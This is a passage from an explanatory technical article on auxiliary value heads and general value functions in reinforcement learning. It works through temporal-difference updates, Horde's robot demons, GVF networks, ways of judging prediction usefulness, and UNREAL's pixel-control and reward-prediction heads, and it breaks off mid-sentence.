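# Auxiliary value heads and general value functions: how extra predictions shape what a network learns

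## Value functions, cumulants and shared networks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In many agents, the neural network that estimates future reward also estimates other quantities, such as how much a robot's camera image will change or how long until its bumper touches something. Each extra estimate comes from its own small output layer, called a head, and all the heads take input from the same lower layers, called the shared network. An auxiliary value head estimates the future sum of some signal, just as reinforcement learning ordinarily does for reward. The quantity it estimates is called a general value function, or GVF.

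Researchers add such heads mainly to speed up learning of the rewarded task. Training on the extra predictions changes the features, the numbers that the shared network computes for each situation, and better features can make the rewarded task easier to learn. That leaves open which features a given set of predictions produces and whether the agent ever starts to act for the sake of the extra signals.

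### Reward, return and value

At each time step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. It chooses actions according to a policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. Real sensors usually show only part of the state, so the network has to build a substitute from observations.

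The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the present return. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s if a given policy chooses every action. The action-value function q(s, a) is the expected return from s if the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. Both depend on the policy, so the same state can have very different values under different policies.

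The simplest way to learn a value function is to wait until everything has played out, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so two successive estimates ought to agree in the same way. For a step from state S to state S′ with reward R, the temporal-difference error measures how far the estimates V fall short of agreement:

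δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

A positive δ means the step went better than V(S) implied. Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, write the update as w ← w + αδ∇V(S), where w is the parameter vector, α is a small step size and ∇V(S) is the direction in parameter space that increases V(S) fastest.

The target of this update, R + γV(S′), includes the learner's own prediction for the next state. Training towards such a target is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner update after a single step, without waiting for the final outcome. However, any error in V(S′) carries over into the target, and the target shifts whenever the network changes.

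### General value functions

Nothing in this machinery requires the accumulated number to be a reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, the work from which the GVF formalism comes, treated a value function as a precise question about the future and the learned estimate as an answer to it. Any signal can then take the place of reward. That signal is the cumulant, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, offers as examples whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is in view. The general form is

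v(s) = E[ Σₖ γ(S₁)γ(S₂)···γ(Sₖ) · c(Sₖ₊₁) ]

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the present state is S₀ = s, the product for k = 0 counts as 1, and E is the average over what may happen. Three choices fix the question:

- The target policy is the way of behaving that the prediction is about. The expectation assumes that this policy selects the actions, whatever the agent is really doing.
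- The cumulant c is the signal whose discounted future sum the GVF predicts.
- The continuation function γ(s) is a discount that may depend on the state. It sets how far ahead the prediction looks.

An ordinary value function is the special case in which c is the reward, γ(s) is constant and the target policy is the agent's own. Sutton and colleagues used a fourth component, a terminal reward z received when the prediction ends. Adding (1 − γ(s))z(s) to the cumulant has the same effect, so the three-part form can omit z without losing generality.

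When the continuation function drops to 0, the prediction stops accumulating, as it would at the end of an episode, but the environment keeps running. For example, a forecast about the first half of a race can end at the halfway mark while the runners continue.

A GVF can predict the number of steps until a robot hits the wall ahead of it. The target policy is to drive forward, the cumulant is 1 on every step, and the continuation is 1 in open space and 0 at the wall. One step from the wall, the robot collects 1 and the continuation of 0 excludes everything later, so the value is 1. The value is 1 + 1 = 2 from two steps away and 1 + 2 = 3 from three steps away.

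The robot can learn these numbers by bootstrapping, without being told the distance. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update sets the estimate to its target, which is 1 plus the current estimate for the next position.

| After | 3 steps away | 2 steps away | 1 step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second run | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third run | 3 | 2 | 1 |

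The robot learns the correct answer for the position nearest the wall first, then for one position farther back on each run. Changing the policy, the cumulant or the continuation changes what the robot predicts. With a continuation of 0.9 in open space, the answers become 2.71, 1.9 and 1. If the cumulant is the motor's energy use, the robot learns to predict how much energy it will spend before impact.

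In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) use the same construction to estimate how long a machine will keep working. Each operating step adds 1, and the continuation falls to 0 at failure. A second kind of cumulant, equal to 1 only on the step into a particular type of failure, gives the probability of that failure when there is no other discounting. Records that end before the machine fails have no final label, but each pair of successive readings in them still supplies a temporal-difference update. The system has no actions, so the predictor cannot be trying to bring about any outcome.

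### Many heads on one network

Let x be the list of features that the shared network computes from an observation, and let θ be the shared network's parameters. In the simplest design head i has its own weights wᵢ, and its output is the weighted sum wᵢ · x. The main task is the reward that training pushes the acting policy to maximise. An auxiliary task is a prediction or control problem that the network learns alongside the main task, or before it. Training them together means minimising one combined loss, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give in the general form

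L = L_main + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₙLₙ

Each Lᵢ measures the error of one auxiliary head, and λᵢ sets how much that error counts.

Suppose that Lᵢ is half the squared temporal-difference error, ½δᵢ². Gradient descent, which shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then does two things. It moves the head's own weights in proportion to λᵢδᵢx. It also passes the error down through the head, so that the features receive a pull of λᵢδᵢwᵢ. The pulls from all the heads add up, and the shared parameters move by

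Δθ = α Jᵀ(g_main + λ₁δ₁w₁ + … + λₙδₙwₙ)

where g_main is the pull from the main loss and J records how each feature responds to each shared parameter.

Suppose, for example, that a main value head with weights (1, 0) and an auxiliary head with weights (0.5, 1) share two features. No reward has arrived, so the main error is 0, while the auxiliary error is 2 and its λ is 0.1. The pull on the features is 0.1 × 2 × (0.5, 1) = (0.1, 0.2). If the features move by that amount, the main head's value estimate for this state rises by 0.1, even though its weights have not changed.

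That side effect can help or harm. When reward is rare, auxiliary errors may be almost the only thing shaping the features, which is the usual argument for auxiliary heads. But two heads can also pull the same feature in opposite directions, and Echchahed and Castro note that no theory guarantees an auxiliary task will benefit the main one. Designers handle this risk in different ways. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics contest, every head's gradient flows into the shared network, and small loss weights keep the auxiliary heads from dominating. The value network in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) learns its features from value and auxiliary losses together, while the gradient of the policy loss never reaches the encoder. *Wiring Matters* (2026) puts a stop-gradient, which blocks the backward flow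 of error, between the auxiliary head and the shared network. The head can then neither disturb nor improve the features, so it needs a separate connection to the policy to have any influence.

### Prediction, control and whose data

A prediction head estimates a cumulant's future sum under a given target policy. A control head estimates the sum under the policy that would maximise it. Sutton and colleagues drew this distinction in 2011, when each predictor still had its own separate weights. A control head normally has one output per action, and its temporal-difference error looks ahead to the best next action:

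δ = c + γ(S′) · maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

Here A is the action that the agent took and Q is the head's estimate of the action value.

Prediction and control heads can give very different outputs in the example of the robot and the wall. Suppose the cumulant is still 1 per step, and the continuation is 0.9 in open space and 0 at the wall. From three steps away, a prediction head for driving forward should output 2.71. A control head should output 10, the infinite sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., because the maximising policy turns aside and never hits anything. That value is correct for the maximising policy even if the robot's main policy is driving it into the wall.

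To learn such a number, the agent must learn about one policy from data produced by another, which is called off-policy learning. In on-policy learning, the two policies are the same. An agent with many target policies can behave in only one way at a time, so its experience will match any one of them only for short stretches. A common correction weights each step by the probability that the target policy would take the action, divided by the probability that the agent's actual policy would take it. If the robot drives forward or turns with probability one half each, and the target policy always drives forward, then forward steps get a weight of two and turns get a weight of zero. The one-step form of the control update above needs no such weight, because the maximum already selects the next action. No correction can make up for missing data. If the robot never turns, its experience contains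 no evidence about what turning is worth.

### Subsidiary goal or scaffolding

An auxiliary head can affect behaviour in two ways. Its cumulant may be a subsidiary goal, meaning the agent chooses some of its actions for the cumulant's sake. Or the head may be scaffolding, meaning it affects behaviour only through the features it helped to form.

The literature's wording supports both readings, sometimes within one paper. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduce an agent that "also maximises many other pseudo-reward functions", where "pseudo-reward" is their word for a cumulant under control. That sounds like an agent with many goals. But they also explain that the agent doesn't directly use the policies that maximise these signals, and that the signals serve only to develop the representation, which is scaffolding as defined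 here.

Some cases are harder to classify. In pixel control, an auxiliary task from Jaderberg and colleagues, the cumulant is the amount of change in regions of the image. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises the possibility that too large a weight on this loss could bias the features towards whatever changes the pixels most, and so indirectly lead the agent to seek out such states. Pixel control would still be scaffolding in that case, though bad scaffolding, because the agent would be pursuing reward with distorted features. It would be a subsidiary goal if the agent took those actions because they change the pixels. Changing the environment can help distinguish the two. An agent that pursues pixel change should switch to whichever action now produces it, even if that earns less reward, while an agent with distorted features has no particular reason to switch.

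Finding a value estimate inside a network does not show that the agent wants the thing being valued, because value estimates can relate to action in different ways. In an agent that acts by taking the action with the highest Q, the value estimate for reward determines the choice directly. An actor–critic agent has a separate policy head that outputs action probabilities. Its value head, the critic, provides a baseline during training, and actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more probable. After training, one can delete the critic and the agent will behave exactly as before, but training has still taught it to pursue reward. The machine-failure predictor of Yan and colleagues has value estimates but takes no actions.

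Deleting a head from a trained agent is therefore a weak test of whether the agent values what the head predicts. If behaviour changes, the head's output was feeding into the choice of action, but perhaps only as information. For example, a designer could wire the robot's steps-to-impact prediction to its brakes without the robot learning to value impact or its avoidance. If behaviour stays the same, the head may have served only to shape the shared network during training, or it may have been a critic for a signal that the policy already pursues.

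A head's output also does not show whether the head helps the agent pursue a goal. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) adds a head that describes the agent's situation in words, including a line that names the current goal. The policy head reads the same shared features as this head and never receives the correct description as input. A head can therefore name a goal without playing any part in pursuing it. Better evidence comes from tracing whether a cumulant affects the acting policy only through the shared features or also through the choice of actions and the policy's training signal. Tests that change an action's effect on the cumulant while keeping its reward the same also provide better evidence.

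## Horde, and networks whose state is made of predictions

Horde was a learning system for robots in which many small learners each estimated a different quantity from the same stream of experience. Sutton and colleagues presented it in 2011 as a way for a robot to store knowledge as a large set of GVF estimates that it could check against its own sensors. Learning those estimates did not change the features used to compute them. Later work on general value function networks required the features themselves to be predictions.

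### Demons and their questions

Sutton and colleagues called each learner a demon. Each demon has its own weights and its own GVF question. Four "question functions" (the target policy, cumulant, continuation function and terminal reward) define the question. The accuracy of the demon's estimate depends on the "answer functions" (its features, the robot's actual behaviour and a parameter λ described below).

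The argument for storing knowledge as value functions is that they give each piece of knowledge a testable meaning. If a robot's database contains the statement that a wall is near, someone has to decide what "near" means and whether the statement is true. But the robot can test a demon's estimate that driving forward will end in a collision after 40 time steps by driving forward and counting. Sutton and colleagues call an estimate accurate to the extent that it matches the true value function.

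Demons can also use one another's predictions. One might learn the probability that the robot would bump into something within a few seconds of moving randomly, which amounts to a concept of being near an obstacle. Another could then use that estimate as its terminal reward to predict whether the robot would be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end.

With many demons learning from one robot's behaviour, most of the learning has to be off-policy. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable when it combines off-policy data with approximate values. Horde used an algorithm called GQ(λ), which keeps a second set of weights h for each demon to prevent this. With λ = 0 and no terminal reward, one step of it is

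δ = c + γ(S′) w · x̄′ − w · x

w ← w + α[δx − γ(S′)(h · x)x̄′]

h ← h + β(δ − h · x)x

Here w holds the demon's main weights, x the features of the current state and action, and x̄′ the next features averaged over the actions that the target policy might take. The term δx is the usual temporal-difference update. The product h · x is a running estimate of δ given the features. The target also depends on w, so changing w moves the target, and the subtracted term uses this estimate to correct for that movement. When λ is above 0, a decaying trace of recent features lets one error adjust several earlier predictions. Computation per step grows only linearly with the number of features, which is why a laptop could run many demons while the robot was moving.

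### Results on the Critterbot

The Critterbot was a custom-built robot with three omnidirectional wheels and a frame sturdy enough to hit walls for hours. In each of two experiments, it ran a single prediction demon. The first learned to predict how many 30-millisecond steps remained before the robot, driving forward, reached an obstacle. Its features recorded only which of 26 intervals the front infrared reading fell into, yet its predictions closely followed the actual counts. The second predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. The experimenters moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and later to a wooden floor. After each move, the prediction adjusted to the new stopping time.

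Eight control demons then learned at once while the robot spun in place at random. Each had to maximise a different sensor reading, such as wheel speed, the magnetometer or one of the infrared sensors. After 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, all eight had learned near-optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken roughly 200,000. Learning in parallel only about halved the robot time, but the same random data could have trained many more demons without running the robot any longer.

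A final demon learned to seek light from 61,200 steps (about eight and a half hours) of random wandering with 27 possible actions. Sutton and colleagues then placed the robot in the middle of its pen, facing away from a lamp, and gave the demon control. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the lamp. Over seven pairs of runs, its light readings were far higher than under the random policy.

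None of this learning changed the features, so Horde gives no evidence on how predictions shape them. The designers laid overlapping grids over the sensor ranges before training, and each feature was 1 when the reading fell in its cell and 0 otherwise. This scheme, called tile coding, has no parameters to train. Each demon also had its own weights, so an error in one could affect another only if the second demon's question used the first's answer. Jaderberg and colleagues, whose agent UNREAL trains a shared network with its control heads, later pointed out that Horde did not learn a representation.

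The Horde experiments do give evidence about goals. They had no main task, and the light-seeking demon had no influence on the robot while the demon was learning. When the demon was given control, its weights did not change, but its value estimates began to select the robot's actions, and the robot then pursued light. Whether the demon's cumulant was a goal depended entirely on whether the designers connected the demon's output to the wheels.

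The designers made that connection by hand for each demon. Sutton and colleagues said it was an important limitation that they had "made only suggestive comments" about how a robot could use such knowledge. They suggested, for example, adjusting an existing policy according to the predicted times to impact and to a stop. In the abstract of a talk the same year, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton proposed that the predictions could together serve as a model of the world for planning.

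### Thousands of predictions in real time

The 2011 experiments used between one and eight demons, with settings chosen for each experiment. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues (2012) tested whether the approach would scale. While a robot followed the walls of its pen, it learned 2,160 predictions about its sensors and feature bits, over horizons from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. All the predictions used the same 6,065 tile-coded features. One cycle of learning and predicting took 55 milliseconds, within the robot's limit of 100, and after about three hours every prediction was more accurate than the best constant guess. These predictions all concerned the policy the robot was following.

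Off-policy predictions are harder to check, because the robot has to stop what it is doing and follow the target policy. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, began with 795 questions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three horizons and five policies that each repeated a single action. The robot ran for 7.3 hours and spent half that time on test runs. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in the observed outcomes.

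With a thousand policies, such testing would be hopeless. White and colleagues therefore switched to a measure that the robot could compute without following any of them, the mean squared projected Bellman error:

MSPBE = E[δx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[δx]

The measure reaches zero when the temporal-difference errors no longer correlate with any feature, at which point the demon has learned all that its update rule can extract from those features. To validate it, the researchers reset the weights of 265 predictions partway through a run and found that the measure followed much the same course as the tested errors. They then trained a thousand predictions on a thousand randomly generated policies, with a cycle time of 85 milliseconds. The projected error fell, though they did not measure how accurate these predictions were. A low value shows that a demon has made good use of its features, but its prediction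 can still be inaccurate if those features lack the relevant information.

### Predictions as a form of memory

Fixed features based on present sensor readings can't distinguish between situations that produce the same readings. For example, a robot with short-range sensors gets the same readings everywhere in the middle of a large empty room, so it can tell how far away the wall is only by keeping some record of the past. That record can be a set of predictions, an idea older than Horde.

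Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, describe the state of a system by predictions for a few tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions. In their example, a system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random, and "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the system is reset when it is already at that end, and 0 otherwise.

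Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A memory of the last ten observations and actions can't reproduce these numbers, because after ten floats it contains only floats and the count is lost. Two predictions are enough, the probability that a reset now would give 1 and the probability that a float followed by a reset would. The pair starts at (1, 0.5), then becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.375), so it always identifies the place in the sequence.

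Updating that pair requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues proved that, with linear rules, a system never needs more tests than the number of states in its smallest standard hidden-state model, so five tests are enough here. They also conjectured that predictions would make good features for learning further predictions, but they ran no experiments on this.

Temporal-difference networks are one way to learn such predictions. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2015; first published in 2005) separates a question network, which defines what each node predicts, from an answer network, which computes the predictions. Node 1 might predict whether an observation bit will be 1 on the next step. If node 2 predicts node 1's value on the next step, it in effect predicts the same bit two steps ahead. A chain of 25 nodes reaches 25 steps ahead, and each node after the first learns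 from the previous node's output without waiting for the outcome.

In a random walk over seven positions, chaining made learning from batches of data much more efficient. For predictions 25 steps ahead, trained on sequences of 50 steps, the typical error was 0.129, compared with 0.297 for a method that waited for the real outcomes. When the weights changed after every step, neither method was clearly better. The advantage in batch training was larger for predictions that depended on particular sequences of up to four actions. After 200 steps of training, the network got 0.14% of these wrong and the waiting method 11.69%, because the waiting method could learn about a sequence only when the robot happened to perform all of it.

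Sutton and Tanner then hid the position, so that the network's only observation was whether it was at one of the two ends. They included the network's previous predictions in its input, and these served as a usable memory: its errors approached zero over 250,000 steps. The network did not always succeed on other problems with hidden state. According to *Temporal-Difference Networks for Dynamical Systems with Continuous Observations and Actions* (2012), Tanner and Sutton added traces like those in GQ(λ) to address some of these shortcomings.

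### General value function networks

Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to recurrent neural networks in *General Value Function Networks*. A recurrent network computes its current state from its previous state and the latest action and observation. Training normally lets the hidden units, the numbers that make up this state, take whatever values reduce the error of the final output. To determine how an early computation affected a later error, the algorithm has to trace the error back through the steps in between. Designers usually trace back only p steps to save computation, so the network may fail to learn about anything that happened earlier.

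In a general value function network, every hidden unit has a GVF question of its own. Training moves unit j towards the target

cⱼ(t+1) + γⱼ(t+1) sⱼ(t+1)

where sⱼ(t+1) is the same unit's value one step later. Each unit thus gets an error signal at every step, even if the final output can't yet be scored. An auxiliary head constrains the shared network much more loosely, since the features only have to contain the information that the head needs, in any form the head can read. Here the features have to equal the predictions. In the experiments of Schlegel and colleagues, the error of the final output never reached the recurrent layer at all, so the chosen predictions were the only thing that shaped the state.

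One unit's prediction can be another's cumulant. With continuation 0 everywhere, a chain of such units can express the tests of Littman and colleagues. If the units form a loop, however, their predictions can grow without limit. For example, if two units each have the other's next value as cumulant and a continuation of 0.95, and both start at 1, the next target for each is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and the values keep growing by that factor. Schlegel and colleagues proved that the estimates converge if the network can store a separate value for every history, there are no loops, each cumulant built from other predictions is a weighted sum of them, and every unit discounts the future enough.

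They compared these networks with ordinary recurrent networks on two artificial time series, where the task was to forecast 12 steps ahead. The prediction-based network's 128 hidden units all predicted the same series, with continuations from 0.1 to 0.95. Its results hardly depended on p, the number of steps that training traced errors back, and it did much better than the ordinary network when p was only 1 or 2. On a sum of four sine waves, it was better at every p tested. On the other series, Mackey–Glass, the ordinary network overtook it once p reached 8, perhaps because the chosen predictions left out something useful.

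The result most relevant to auxiliary heads comes from a third network in this comparison, an ordinary recurrent network with the same 128 GVFs attached as auxiliary tasks. It was therefore given the same information about what was worth predicting. The auxiliary tasks did not help on either series, and they noticeably hurt performance on Mackey–Glass.

The contrast was similar in Compass World, a grid with coloured walls where the agent sees only the colour directly in front of it. Away from the walls everything looks white, and the task is to know which wall the agent is facing. A network of 40 GVF units reached almost perfect accuracy with p = 1. Using the same GVFs as auxiliary tasks helped the ordinary networks too, but much less, and with larger p the differences disappeared. These results suggest that predictions help most as direct constraints when the usual training signal reaches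 back too few steps to build a memory. They concern only forecasting, because no unit's cumulant influenced any action.

### Choosing the questions

The good result in Compass World depended on the questions. Schlegel and colleagues tried several sets there, with the same architecture on top:

| Hidden units predict | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each colour over eight horizons when going forward, ending at any wall (40 units) | Fast learning, near-perfect accuracy |
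| The same, but without ending at a wall (40 units) | Clearly worse; values can reach about 100 |
| Only the five answers that the task asks for (5 units) | Learned eventually, with p = 8 and a better optimiser |
| Hand-designed set, including predictions of predictions (40 units) | Lower final error, no clear gain in speed |
| Each colour exactly 1 to 8 steps ahead (40 units) | Very poor |

The failure of the five-unit set shows that predictions can be sufficient as a state and still be poor training targets. Once correct, the five predictions contain everything the task requires, but the network needs a good state to learn them and doesn't have one until it has learned them. The wider set avoids this problem because it includes short-range predictions that the network can learn early.

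Schlegel and colleagues chose the questions themselves and left open how an agent might find its own. Later work on automatic question selection takes up that problem. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) returned to question networks as a source of auxiliary tasks and observed that several familiar auxiliary tasks, such as predicting reward or the end of an episode, are small question networks.

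### Accurate predictions that are no use

Horde's claim to represent knowledge rests on the accuracy of its predictions. Kearney and Pilarski (2019) argue in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* that accuracy is not enough. They trained two predictors of a robot arm's elbow angle over roughly the next two and a half seconds, using the same GVF question but different features. One predictor's output rose and fell before the angle did. The other's only followed the present angle but had lower error, so accuracy alone would rank it as better knowledge.

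A more accurate prediction can be less useful, especially when the event is rare. Suppose a robot has one collision in 1,000 steps. A forecaster that never warns is wrong once. Another warns just before the collision but also gives five false alarms, so it is wrong five times. If a collision counts as a loss of 100 and an emergency stop as a loss of 1, a robot that stops at every warning from the second forecaster has a total loss of 6, while a robot relying on the first has a loss of 100. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction as the reduction in expected loss that an optimal decision-maker gets from it. In this example, the value is 94 for the second forecaster and 0 for the first. Applying this definition requires a decision and its losses, but Horde's demons were supposed to gather knowledge before anyone had specified either.

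In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) showed how the problem spreads when one prediction is built on another. In a square pen in the game Minecraft, an agent had to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached forward. One version used features computed from 100 pixels, and the other used a single feature that was always 1, so its prediction could only drift up while the agent was touching a wall and down again afterwards. The single-feature version scored better on RUPEE, a measure of learning progress that estimates the same projected error White and colleagues relied on.

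The formula for the projected error shows how that can happen. With one feature that always equals 1, it reduces to the square of the average δ. It is therefore zero whenever the errors average to zero, even if the prediction is wrong in every state. The ordinary Bellman error, which leaves out the projection, has a related flaw. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) gives a case with γ = 0.99 in which two value functions have the same Bellman error although one is off by 100 and the other by 1. If an estimate is 100 too high everywhere, its target is 99 too high, so the two differ by only 1.

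Kearney and colleagues then used each touch prediction as the cumulant for two more predictions, of whether there was a wall to the left or right. The pair built on the single-feature touch prediction predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and one on the left as it turned away. Their RUPEE scores were only slightly worse than those of the sound versions. The researchers could see the failure because the pen was simple enough for them to know the right answers. A robot in an ordinary building would not have those answers.

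One reply is to judge predictions by how well they support control. Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, point to Pavlovian control, in which a learned prediction triggers a fixed response. In an experiment by Modayil and Sutton, a robot predicted a collision and took evasive action before it happened, which reduced the strain on its motors. A predictor that only tracked collisions as they happened could not have triggered the response in time. Other researchers have used learned predictions in laser welding and artificial limbs, but Kearney and Pilarski note that engineers chose both the predictions and how the system used them. These successes show that a well-chosen GVF can be useful, but not how an agent would recognise one by itself.

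Kearney and colleagues instead judge a prediction by how the learner's own parameters behave. They give every weight its own step size α, which grows when successive updates push the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they don't. A large weight with a small step size indicates a feature that matters and has settled, so they score a prediction by the average of |w|/α. In the Minecraft pen, this score separated the good touch predictions from the useless ones at both levels. Günther and colleagues found adaptive step sizes practical on a prosthetic arm with 26 joints. The adaptive step sizes performed as well as a carefully hand-tuned one and also revealed patterns typical of failing sensors.

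The evidence that the score measures usefulness is still limited, since it comes from one simulated room and a comparison with a predictor that its designers deliberately impaired. The score also measures how well the features suit the prediction, so a demon with excellent features for forecasting an idle motor's temperature would score well whether or not any decision depended on that temperature.

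## UNREAL: control heads whose policies never act

A prediction that no decision uses can still be worth learning if it improves the features that other decisions depend on. Jaderberg and colleagues designed their 2016 agent, UNREAL, around that possibility. Its control heads never choose actions. Unlike Horde's demons, they share a network with the policy that plays the game. UNREAL has in effect 400 of these heads, one for each small patch of the screen, and each estimates how much change the agent could produce in its patch.

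### The parts of the agent

The base agent is an actor–critic trained with A3C, in which many copies of the agent (here 32) play in parallel and update one set of parameters. Each frame, an 84-by-84 colour image, passes through two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and then a layer of 256 units. An LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, takes that layer's output along with the last action and reward, and the policy and value heads both read the LSTM's output. Each copy also keeps its latest 2,000 steps, a little over two minutes of play in the 3D games, in a replay buffer. After every 20 steps, the agent makes one ordinary A3C update and one round of auxiliary updates from the buffer.

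The 400 control heads come from pixel control, which divides the central 80 by 80 pixels of the image into a 20-by-20 grid of cells, each four pixels square. A cell's cumulant is the average absolute change in its pixels since the previous frame. For every cell and every action, the network estimates the discounted change that would follow if the agent took that action and then acted to change that cell as much as possible. The 3D games have 17 actions, so the network makes 6,800 estimates per frame. A small upsampling network produces them from the LSTM's output.

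The heads learn by n-step Q-learning. For each cell the loss is

L_Q = E[ (c₁ + γc₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ + γⁿ maxₐ Q⁻(Sₙ, a) − Q(S₀, A₀))² ]

where Q⁻ is the estimate from an earlier copy of the parameters. Suppose a cell changes by 0.1, 0 and 0.3 over three steps, γ is 0.9, and the best estimate from there on is 1. The target is 0.1 + 0 + 0.243 + 0.729 = 1.072, and a present estimate of 0.8 moves up towards it.

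All this experience comes from the policy that plays for reward. One-step Q-learning needs no correction for that, but in an n-step return the second and later pixel changes depend on the actions that policy took next, and the loss does not correct for this. The heads therefore only approximate the values of a policy that maximises pixel change, and the approximation is biased towards the values of the policy the agent already follows.

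The reward-prediction head receives three consecutive frames, encoded by the shared convolutional layers, and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. In many games nearly every reward is zero, so a head that always predicted zero would almost always be right but would learn nothing about rewarding situations. UNREAL avoids this by drawing half of the training samples from moments just before a non-zero reward. This oversampling would distort a value estimate, which has to reflect how often rewards arrive, but it is harmless here because nothing else in the agent uses the head's predictions. The head bypasses the LSTM, so it shapes only the convolutional layers.

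Value replay gives the existing value head extra training on 20-step sequences from the buffer, this time without oversampling, so that the head can quickly use features that reward prediction has just formed. It influences behaviour more directly than the other additions because the critic's estimates affect how the policy learns. But its cumulant is the main reward, so it can't introduce a second goal.

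### Weighting the losses

The combined loss is

L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ + λ_RP L_RP

with one term each for the base agent, value replay, pixel control and reward prediction. Jaderberg and colleagues fixed λ_VR and λ_RP at 1. For pixel control they drew a new weight for each run, between 0.01 and 0.1 on the 3D games and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, because Atari games differ widely in how much their pixels change.

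These weights are larger than they look. The pixel-control term sums over 400 cells, so a λ_PC of 0.01 is equivalent to a weight of 4 on the average cell's loss. The units of the cumulant also matter, because larger values produce larger errors and have a stronger effect on the features.

### Results

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D platform. In some levels the agent gathers fruit, in others it finds a goal in a maze, and two are games of laser tag. The researchers tried 50 random settings of the learning rate and one other parameter, then averaged the scores of the best three runs, with 100% being an expert human's score.

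| 13 Labyrinth levels | A3C alone | UNREAL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 54% | 87% |
| Median score | 45% | 92% |

The mean rose from 54 to 87, a factor of about 1.6, and the median slightly more than doubled. The paper describes the mean as having more than doubled, which doesn't match these figures. UNREAL also learned much faster, reaching A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps on average and an eighteenth on one maze. It needed less experience but not necessarily less computing time, because it does more training per step.

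On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human level and its median was 250%. The mean is much higher because a minority of games had very high scores. On both Atari and Labyrinth, UNREAL was also less sensitive to hyperparameter settings than A3C. On Labyrinth, each auxiliary task improved the base agent on its own, and combining tasks improved it further.

### Control, prediction and reconstruction

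Jaderberg and colleagues argued that learning to control pixels, rather than just predict them, emphasizes how actions affect what the agent sees. They compared pixel control to a baby moving its hands and watching what happens. To estimate how much it could change a patch of the screen, a network has to represent what is movable, what is within reach and which actions lead there. Those features are likely to be useful for other tasks too.

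They tested the argument by comparing pixel control with two simpler auxiliary losses on three maze levels, retuning the parameters for each method. One loss trained the network to reconstruct the input image. The other trained it to predict the immediate pixel change, which is the same cumulant as in pixel control but without the look-ahead or the maximisation. Pixel control did best, followed by predicting the change and then reconstruction. Reconstruction sped up early learning but left the final scores below those of A3C with no auxiliary loss.

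Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that reconstruction trains the network mainly to represent whatever fills the image. A maze wall covers thousands of pixels and an apple only a few, so a network can greatly reduce its reconstruction error while ignoring the apple. They did not test this explanation directly. Later designs rest on the same diagnosis. For example, the agent in *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) reconstructs only the parts of the image relevant to its task. *JEDI* (2026) reports evidence that points the same way. An agent that learns a predictive model of Atari games performed slightly worse on five of them when gradients from an image decoder also shaped its features, and worst when a separately trained image compressor supplied the features.

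The three-way comparison favours control heads over one-step prediction, but it does not show that maximisation was the reason. Pixel control differs from predicting immediate change both in covering many future steps and in maximising pixel change. A head that predicted long-run pixel change under the agent's own policy would have separated these two factors, but Jaderberg and colleagues did not include one.

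They also tried feature control, in which the cumulant is the activation of a hidden unit in the agent's own network. Their version used the 2,592 units of the second convolutional layer. If one unit responds to doorways, its control head learns which actions bring doorways into view. Nobody has to choose the cumulants, because training for reward has already produced units that respond to relevant things. But a unit that responds to doorways now may respond to something else as training continues, and its head then has to learn to control that instead. Feature control improved on A3C in a preliminary test on a single level.

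### What the formal objective maximises

Jaderberg and colleagues write the agent's overall objective as choosing the parameters θ that maximise

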